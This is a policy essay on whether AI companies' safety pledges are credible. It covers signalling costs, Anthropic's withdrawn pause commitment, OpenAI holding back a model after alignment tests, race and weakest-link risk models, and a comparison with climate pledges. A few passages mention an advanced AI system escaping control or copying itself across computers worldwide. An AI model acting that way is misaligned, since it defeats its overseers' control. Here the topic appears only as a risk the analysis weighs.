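| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for AI |
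|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the outset | No | Building facilities for testing models |
| Reducible | At the outset | Yes, the sender can recover it by following through | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing to verify AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who backs down pays | Publicly committing to test models |

Most AI pledges belong in the last row of the table, if they belong there at all. A public promise to test models constrains a company only if somebody would notice a breach and make the company suffer for it, and is otherwise cheap talk.

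A small penalty may not make a pledge much more believable. In Quek's experiments, three of the four kinds of cost made a signal more believable than a free one only when the cost was high. The fourth kind, reducible costs, added credibility even when low. These experiments measured how much observers believed the signals, which may differ from how much belief the signals deserved.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

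The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was one of the most ambitious attempts by an AI company to constrain itself. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards for more capable models (Anthropic, 2023). The company said that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

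Anthropic predicted that its commitment to pause would impose "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and it undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It would loosen the commitment substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

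In the next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, note that the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

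The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records other changes. In 2024 the company stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards when models showed an early ability to copy themselves. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its next security standard had to stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said that the weapons threat came mainly from people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

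Later that month Anthropic applied its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, these included classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this protection, but acted because it could no longer rule out the need.

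The policy seems to have changed what people at Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without the policy, the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons. The effort involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky was a senior figure in the effort, so his account is not independent evidence, but it is specific and includes doubts about whether the result was worth so much work.

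### Why Anthropic withdrew it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained the pause commitment. Semafor reported that a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Tests had left it unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The company also might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found the strongest level of security against state-backed thieves was "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace.

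Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. When a company's own findings can trigger a pledge, the company has a reason to avoid those findings, which can make its test results less reliable as evidence.

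In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of its relevant competitors had strong safety measures and it had yet to match them. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met. In April it added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" this.

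### Critics and defenders

Press coverage was harsh. Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), described the replacement as a nonbinding framework that Anthropic says can and will change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), collected the arguments on both sides and concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. The AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. If he is right, Anthropic had already gained much of the benefit of its promise by the time it withdrew the promise.

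The two sides disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky says the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not follow. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The documents mostly support Habryka. The 2023 text allowed revisions, but its emergency clause was narrow, and the text ruled out using the danger of other companies' models as an excuse. Anthropic added the broad exception for competitors a year later. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who defends the new policy, accepts that the early text and many employees' statements, including some of his own, made the commitments seem more ironclad than they were.

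Commentators disagree less about the decision itself. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for the broken promise. Mowshowitz preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later. Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive, partly because the new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They had never thought a pause likely. Chris Painter of METR, which had worked on the original idea with Karnofsky, welcomed the transparency but worried that danger could now grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

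The main lesson for outsiders is that the damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to make it keep a promise. Anthropic expected anger over breaking its commitment and did it anyway, so it presumably judged that the damage to its reputation would hurt it less than keeping the commitment. This is like the careful developer's cost in the earlier example rising from 2 to more than 5. If neither kind of company would keep a pledge, making it doesn't show which kind a company is. Karnofsky came close to saying this when he wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

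Anthropic's 2025 safeguards are better evidence about the company than its pause commitment was. They required work and blocked some legitimate customer requests, and the company introduced them before it was sure it had to.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over poor results on alignment tests. According to Reuters, the company had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI bore the kind of cost that such promises are about, because it had already paid to develop the model and gave up the revenue from selling it while competitors kept selling theirs.

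After Anthropic's change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said that when a company promises to do something safe and expensive in the future, it backs out when the time comes, and that he could recall only one exception. The later GPT-6.1 Astra decision is at least a partial second exception, since OpenAI applied its own standards even though doing so hurt the company.

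How much the delay reveals depends on what a careless company would have done in the same position. A careless company might also have held the model back, for either of two reasons. The model's faults could have driven away customers, and another incident would have been unusually damaging while California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The delay was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. These points weaken the signal but don't remove it, because a company that cared only about speed could have released the model with a warning.

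The decision does not refute Karnofsky's prediction either. OpenAI withheld one model but kept developing others, which falls well short of a significant pause. Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise. Companies may delay without a pause commitment, or make one and never use it.

A delay can also be a signal to governments and competitors about the technology. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signalled that it considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky accepts this could be true in some circumstances, but expected that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors. He also argued that a company's call for everyone to slow down is more credible when that company is winning. The disagreement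 depends partly on whether Anthropic could show others convincing evidence of danger, which it said it lacked.

### Resolve, competence and cheap measures

A costly signal shows that a company is serious, but not that it has chosen the right measure. Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have led it to neglect many small, "unsexy" improvements to its general security. An outsider who saw the money and effort could have correctly concluded that the company cared about security and still overestimated how secure it was. Similarly, OpenAI's decision shows that it was willing to act on a bad test result, but gives little evidence about whether the tests would catch a subtler fault in the next model.

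Some useful measures reveal almost nothing about a company's concern for the public, because they require little sacrifice or benefit the company anyway. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to authorise access to model weights. This rule could prevent a theft, but any company would want to protect such a valuable asset, so adopting it is weak evidence of concern for the public. Karnofsky argues that companies should look for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". That is a sensible aim, but it tends to favour measures with little value as signals.

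In Spence's theory, a signal works because it costs one kind of sender more than the other, so a good signal can cost a careful company little. A developer with little to hide loses little by opening its records to critics, while one that has been cutting corners loses a great deal.

### Ranking the common commitments

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators could use this theory to find signals that accompany firm assurances of good behaviour. The ranking below is a judgement based on how differently each act would affect careful and careless developers.

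| Rank | Commitment or act | Effect on a careless developer | How much it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholding a finished model, with outsiders confirming the reason | Loses revenue for a benefit it does not value | A lot |
| 2 | Giving independent reviewers full access and freedom to publish | Risks exposure | A lot |
| 3 | Letting staff raise safety concerns in public | Risks exposure, if staff speak up | A fair amount |
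| 4 | Adding costly safeguards that outsiders can test | Pays for work it would rather skip | Some |
| 5 | Promising to pause at thresholds the company judges itself | Pays nothing until a threshold is near, then can revise the promise | Little |
| 6 | Publishing a safety framework | Writes a vague one | Very little |
| 7 | Signing a joint statement or joining a forum | Pays almost nothing | Almost nothing |

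Withholding a model and accepting independent review rank close together in the top two places. Withholding a model costs more, but outsiders can rarely confirm the reason for it, and without that confirmation it would probably rank below review. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic has been slow to require independent review because a reviewer could use private information to criticise the company in public, and Anthropic would have "relatively little recourse". That risk is also why review ranks so high. Anthropic was running trials of external review in early 2026, but its policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic has also been able to request one.

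A commitment can move up or down this list. Anthropic's safety framework was informative in 2023 because it was the first, and the company could not be sure that any competitor would follow. Now that California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, a new one from such a developer shows little more than compliance with the law. A promise to pause would move up if an independent body judged whether its thresholds had been met and the company had deposited a large sum that it would lose if it did not pause.

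## Why the least-constrained developer can set the level of risk

Even if every company that signed a safety pledge were careful, one that did not sign could still cause a catastrophe. How much the signers' care reduces the risk depends on how developers' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules for combining efforts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with walls around a city. Under the sum rule, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the builders' total effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height, and attackers cross at its lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

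Counting policies means treating risk reduction as a sum in which every law or signature adds the same amount. Under the weakest-link rule, another careful developer adds nothing unless the least careful one improves. Varian showed that a system tends to become more reliable as people join it under the sum rule, but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds care burdensome. Safety research that anyone can copy is closer to the best-shot rule, under which the best single effort determines the result, so one excellent testing laboratory may do more to reduce risk than ten institutes without technical staff.

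One advantage of the weakest-link rule is that people who shirk also lower their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that participants left the work to others least often under this rule and most often under the best-shot rule. But this advantage matters less when people disagree about how much protection is worth. In Varian's model, the person with the least to gain from protection, relative to its cost, sets the level for everyone, and the others have no reason to do more. An AI developer that doubts the danger and expects to profit from speed would be in that person's position.

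### An example with ten developers

Suppose ten developers each have some chance of causing a disaster, and these chances are independent. The total risk is one minus the chance that all ten avoid a disaster:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

In an invented example where nine developers each have a 1% risk and the tenth has 10%, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.90, or 17.8%.

| Situation | Risk from each of the nine | Risk from the tenth | Total risk |
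|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1% | 10% | 17.8% |
| Rules make the nine safer | 0.1% | 10% | 10.8% |
| Rules make only the tenth safer | 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| Rules make the nine safer but drive business to the tenth | 0.1% | 18% | 18.7% |

If the tenth developer does not change, regulating the other nine removes 7 percentage points of risk, so it is still worthwhile. Regulating only the tenth removes slightly more than 8. A count of regulated developers would be nine for the second row and one for the third, although the third row is safer.

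In the last row, the total risk is higher than before even though nine of the ten developers are under effective rules. This could happen if customers, staff or investors moved to the tenth developer to avoid the rules, and the extra money let it build more dangerous models. For example, some customers might leave a company whose safeguards block harmless requests. The shift would have to be large, because the rules on the nine reduce total risk unless they push the tenth developer's risk above about 17%.

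In the example, making the nine safer still helps, so it is not a pure case of the weakest-link rule. It would be one if the developers' risks were closely linked. Suppose every developer's outcome depends on the same unknown fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, and each developer fails if the problem is harder than its precautions can handle. Any problem too hard for the nine would then also be too hard for the tenth, so the total risk at the start is 10%. It stays there however careful the nine become, but falls to 1% if the tenth becomes as careful as the nine were at the start.

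### Whether the premises hold

The argument that one developer can undo the work of the rest assumes that some developer stays outside the rules, that it is capable enough to cause the harm, and that others cannot contain the result.

It is fairly clear that some developers face few effective constraints, and some of them are in places that have AI laws. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index are based in the United States, China and Europe. The American company, xAI, updated its safety framework as legal deadlines approached, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's danger thresholds to a decision about release. So a developer can be covered by a law and appear in a count of signatories while remaining the least constrained developer.

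It is less certain that the least careful developers are capable enough to cause the worst harms. Mistral, for example, came last in the institute's index, but Schwab and colleagues say its models fall below California's frontier threshold, judging by estimates of the computing power used to train them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. These models generally trail the best closed ones, but how much the lag matters depends on the harm. They are already good enough for ordinary cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open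 models" or illegally resold access to other models.

This is good evidence that safeguards on the leading models do not stop determined attackers from getting help elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, since the NCSC said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. But the most capable models can now do considerably more. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open-weight models reach that level later, people no developer has screened will have access to the same ability.

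An objection to one of Hirshleifer's examples bears on whether others can contain the harm. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods everyone once it rises above the lowest dyke. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, pointed out that a worried resident could also build a dyke along the boundary with a neighbour and stay dry whatever the neighbour did. If two people share a square island equally, the boundary adds 50% to the length of the worried resident's dyke.

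Cyber defence resembles that inner dyke. An organisation can fix known flaws and disconnect systems that don't need to be online, and it will be safer whichever model the attacker uses. This work falls to the defenders rather than the careless developer, but they can contain at least some of the harm. An inner dyke is much harder to build against a contagious pathogen, or against an AI system that has copied itself to computers around the world.

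### When developers respond to each other

The ten-developer example assumes that each company's level of care stays the same, apart from the effect of displaced business. In practice, a careless rival may also make the others less careful. Anthropic cited this kind of competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is that team's safety level. The teams' enmity *e* ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad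 for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equal teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so its expected loss from the added danger is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ set to 1, the risks are as follows.

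| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

The teams in this model are all equally careful by nature, but adding another raises the risk because it intensifies the race. More information can also raise the risk, because a leading team that knows a rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners. If all the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

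*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. These findings are tentative because they come from exploratory analysis after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the rival and everybody else too.

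### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one developer can achieve alone. In this model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but it also makes a lab less likely to win a large commercial prize. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, which is the risk rate added up over time, by at least

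*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards. κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule moved all three labs together, no lab would lose ground to a rival, the industry would take the whole hazard into account, and the threshold would fall to 0.25% a month.

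| Policy | Share of computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% each | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% each | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of what the common rule does, less than the third you would expect from counting labs. Its rivals slow down somewhat here, which is the opposite of displacement. But if the prize is small compared with the labs' other stakes, rivals respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

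Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord asks companies for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord would add six signatures to a tally of commitments, but in Gan's model it does not slow the race. It could still lead companies to do more safety work. In the model, if all three labs raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster.

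These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by another group and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the risk starts at 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The general result, that binding every lab lowers risk much more than binding one, is more reliable than any of the figures.

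The model also suggests that open models, usually seen as a risk, could weaken the incentive to race. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases come late and omit some of the research, so they remove only part of the incentive. They also give more people access to dangerous capabilities, which the model does not cover.

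In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). *Racing to Ruin* models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may race forever. If each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, the race always ends in disaster.

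This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models concern different kinds of information. A developer has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, and a reason to stop if it knows the rival has stopped. An arrangement for verifying pauses could therefore matter more than many additional pledges. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of two firms, faster progress in safety research also makes the firms more likely to slow down, though racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

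### Reasons the largest developers may matter more

Many harms from AI grow with the number of people who use a product, and most people use the products of a few large companies. If nine regulated companies serve 95% of users and rules halve the harm per user, total harm falls by 47.5%, even if a tenth company serving the other 5% does nothing. A law on companion chatbots can therefore work well without covering every developer.

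Schwab and colleagues note that the few companies that train the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China. Two governments could therefore regulate most of the developers who might cause the worst harms. This is a good objection to the idea that some unregulated company will always undo the effect of the rules. But it depends on how long frontier capabilities stay expensive to build, and on whether the companies that have them keep control of their models.

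Companies outside a large market may also follow its rules to sell there. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that Europe's data protection law spread this way because companies had to rebuild their data-handling systems and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. The EU's AI rules could spread similarly where they require changes to the model itself. But the prospect of European sales gives little incentive to a developer that doesn't need that market, and none to a criminal who has downloaded a model.

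If careful developers are the first to reach a dangerous capability, defenders have time to prepare before others catch up. Suppose open-weight models reach a new level of hacking ability nine months after the leaders. That gives a software company enough time to find and fix its flaws if the work takes six months, but not if it takes a year. This lead is probably the best reason to regulate the leading developers even when others remain outside the rules. It is also a reason not to slow the leaders so much that the lead disappears. The time may already be short for cyberattacks, since the NCSC advised in December that security fixes be installed within hours.

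### Which harms fit the weakest-link rule

| Harm | How developers' efforts combine | Whose conduct matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm to chatbot users | Roughly a sum, weighted by use | The largest companies |
| Ordinary cyberattacks | Between a sum and the weakest link | Careless developers, and the organisations under attack |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Close to the weakest link | The least careful developer whose model is capable enough |
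| Loss of control over an advanced system | Close to the weakest link | The least careful frontier developer |

An AI-assisted pandemic is probably the risk that fits this pattern most closely. An attacker needs only one model that will help, can choose the one with the weakest safeguards, and could cause harm far beyond the developer's country or customers. With loss of control, one escaped system might also be enough to cause such harm. But for now fewer developers could build such a system, so rules covering all of them would be easier to write.

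For these two harms, how strictly the least careful capable developer is regulated matters more than how many developers are under some rule. Varian's analysis of liability supports a similar approach. Under the weakest-link rule, making those who cause a failure pay for it does not generally produce the right amount of care. Having a court set a standard that everyone must meet, and making those who fall short of it pay when the system fails, works better.

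## Climate laws and pledges compared with emissions

If counting policies is informative in any field, it should be in climate policy, where countries' efforts add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever country emits it, so one careless country can't undo everyone else's cuts in the way that one careless AI developer might undo everyone else's precautions. Governments have also adopted thousands of climate policies since the 1990s, and researchers can compare these with measured greenhouse gas emissions.

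### Three gaps between the goal and emissions

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own targets for cutting emissions. These pledges can fall short of the agreed goal, governments can enact policies that fall short of their pledges, and those policies can cut emissions by less than expected.

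The UN Environment Programme estimates the first two gaps every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) gives the newest projections. Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, publishes similar estimates in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| If governments... | Warming this century, UNEP | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker |
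|---|---|---|
| only continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C, or 1.9°C counting every announced target |

According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% below their 2025 level if every country kept its current pledge. The path that UNEP now uses for the 1.5°C goal requires a 45% cut, and even then warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C before falling. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, puts the 2035 gap between the pledges and the goal at 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, more than a quarter of what the world emitted in 2025.

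Under the benchmark UNEP used a year earlier, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The reported gap is smaller because the old path is no longer achievable and UNEP has replaced it with one that allows more warming. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, warned that the smaller gap was not a sign of progress.

The gap between near-term pledges and enacted policy looks small, at 0.1 or 0.2°C of projected warming, partly because many pledges are weak. Rogelj notes that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set them well above the emissions that current trends would produce anyway. When a country's policies already lead to lower emissions than its target, Climate Action Tracker uses the policies instead of the target. The gap is much wider for the long-term targets that many countries have set for the middle of the century. About half a degree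 of projected warming depends on whether governments meet them.

The number of pledges is a poor guide to either gap. About two thirds of all countries have submitted new pledges, but those submitted after UNEP's previous report barely changed its projections. Climate Action Tracker also left its 2.6°C estimate unchanged after the latest round of pledges closed. But it found that removing the targets of one country, the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement, adds 0.06–0.07°C of warming.

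The warming projections also change for reasons unrelated to policy. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the estimate for pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, but 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method. Beament (2026) explains in *World goes over climate cliff* that Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C in 2026, returning to its 2021–2024 level. The group's analysts attribute the rise mostly to updated data and refined projections. A change of a tenth of a degree is therefore weak evidence about a year's policymaking.

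No single figure measures the third gap, between enacted policy and emissions. Projections for current policies generally assume that governments carry out the policies and that the policies work roughly as planned. Researchers can observe emissions, which were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since. Climate policy may explain some of the slowdown, but so could cheaper solar panels or weaker economic growth. Separating these causes requires an estimate of what emissions would have been without the policies.

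### Which pledges to believe

Other researchers have tried to judge pledges before their results are known. Rogelj and colleagues (2023), in *Credibility Gap in Net-Zero Climate Targets Leaves World at High Risk*, assessed 35 net-zero emissions targets on whether each was legally binding, whether the government had a credible plan for meeting it, and whether current policies were already set to reduce emissions over the next decade. About 90% of the targets earned only "lower" or "much lower" confidence, though a simple count would have included all 35.

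For *Determining the Credibility of Commitments in International Climate Policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed 829 experts, including diplomats and scientists who work on climate agreements. The experts tended to find the most ambitious pledges the most credible, and they rated Europe highly on both ambition and credibility. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than its economic interests did.

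This seems to conflict with the observation that countries on track to meet their targets have usually set weak ones. Both could be true if Europe is an exception, or if the experts gave governments they think highly of better ratings for both ambition and credibility. The survey records beliefs, whereas UNEP compares targets with projected emissions, so UNEP's warning about weak targets probably deserves more weight. The share of countries on track is therefore a misleading measure of success, because a government can get on track by promising less.

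### The average climate law

The best evidence in favour of counting comes from Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation*. They used a database of climate laws kept at the London School of Economics, and compared the number of laws in 133 countries with carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP from 1999 to 2016. In simplified form, their model is

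ln(emissions / GDP) = country effect + year effect + β₁ × recent laws + β₂ × older laws + controls

Recent laws are those from the past three years. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as whether they have rivers suitable for hydropower. The year effect accounts for changes that affect every country. The remaining variation shows whether a country's emissions fell faster than usual, and faster than elsewhere, after it passed more laws.

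In an invented example, one country passes two laws and its emissions per unit of GDP fall by 10%, while those of a similar country with no new laws fall by 6%. The method attributes the extra 4 percentage points to the two laws, or 2 points each.

Eskander and Fankhauser estimated that each law reduced emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. At the second rate, ten laws would reduce them by about 17%. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament rather than executive orders and strategies, and from countries with a strong rule of law. They also estimated that without climate laws, the world would have emitted 5.9 billion tonnes more in 2016, which is more than the United States emitted that year.

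Over the same period, the number of climate laws and global emissions both rose. The study supports the claim that climate laws reduce emissions, but total emissions can rise even if every law works, so the number of laws does not show whether emissions are rising or falling.

Part of the difference comes from measuring emissions per unit of GDP. If emissions per unit of GDP fall by 2% in a year and the economy grows by 3%, total emissions still rise by about 1%. Dividing by GDP is a sensible way to judge a law, since legislators do not usually intend a climate law to shrink the economy, but warming depends on total emissions.

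### The few policies that large cuts followed

Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence against counting policies as a measure of progress, in *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*. They studied about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted between 1998 and 2022 in electricity, industry, buildings and transport. They started with large emission cuts rather than estimating the policies' average effect. They used a statistical procedure to search for sudden drops in a sector's emissions that its economy, population, weather and comparison countries could not explain, then checked whether the government had introduced or tightened a policy at about that time.

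The study found 69 large drops in a sector's emissions and linked 63 of them to policy. Those 63 cuts averaged about 19% of the sector's emissions and totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. UNEP's 2026 report appears to draw on the same result. According to Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), the UNEP report states that 63 of 69 large cuts between 2000 and 2020 came within two years of a new or stronger policy.

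Most of the successes involved several measures at once. In British electricity, for example, the government introduced a minimum carbon price in 2013 alongside subsidies for renewable power and, later, a plan to close coal plants. Subsidies and regulations often had little detectable effect on their own but did better when combined with a carbon price. Taxes were the main exception, since they could produce a large cut in emissions alone.

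Several policies can contribute to one emissions cut, so more than 63 of the 1,500 climate policies were involved in the 63 cuts. The method also can't detect a policy that reduces emissions by 1% a year for ten years, because no single year stands out. Dividing 63 by 1,500, which gives about 4%, therefore doesn't give the share of climate policies that work.

### How both findings can be true

A set of climate laws can reduce emissions on average even when most of the laws do nothing. Suppose 10 out of 100 laws each cut emissions by 1 million tonnes and the other 90 have no effect. The average is then a cut of 100,000 tonnes per law.

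| Laws | Effect of each on emissions | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% cut | 0.50 points |
| 40 | 0.7% cut | 0.28 points |
| 55 | None | 0 |
| All 100 | | 0.78% cut |

A study of average effects would find that each law cuts emissions by 0.78%, which matches Eskander and Fankhauser's short-term estimate. A search for large drops would find only five successes. The typical law in this example has no effect, so one more law is weak evidence that emissions will fall unless the kind of law is also known.

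The two estimates of actual emission cuts are harder to reconcile. All the large cuts that Stechemesser and colleagues found add up to at most 1.8 billion tonnes, less than a third of the 5.9 billion that Eskander and Fankhauser credit to climate laws in 2016 alone. Countries outside the 41 that Stechemesser and colleagues studied could account for some of the difference, and small, gradual effects could account for much more. The 5.9 billion may also include cuts that laws did not cause.

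### Growth, fuel prices and political will

Both studies try to remove the effects of other changes. Eskander and Fankhauser account for growth by dividing emissions by GDP and allowing for economic cycles. Their year effects remove a change in the world oil price if it affects all countries equally, but changes in fuel prices often affect countries differently. Shale drilling made gas cheap in the United States and led power companies there to burn less coal, but it had much less effect on prices in Europe or Asia. If the United States passed climate laws in the same years, the estimated effect of those laws could include some of the fall in emissions caused by cheap gas.

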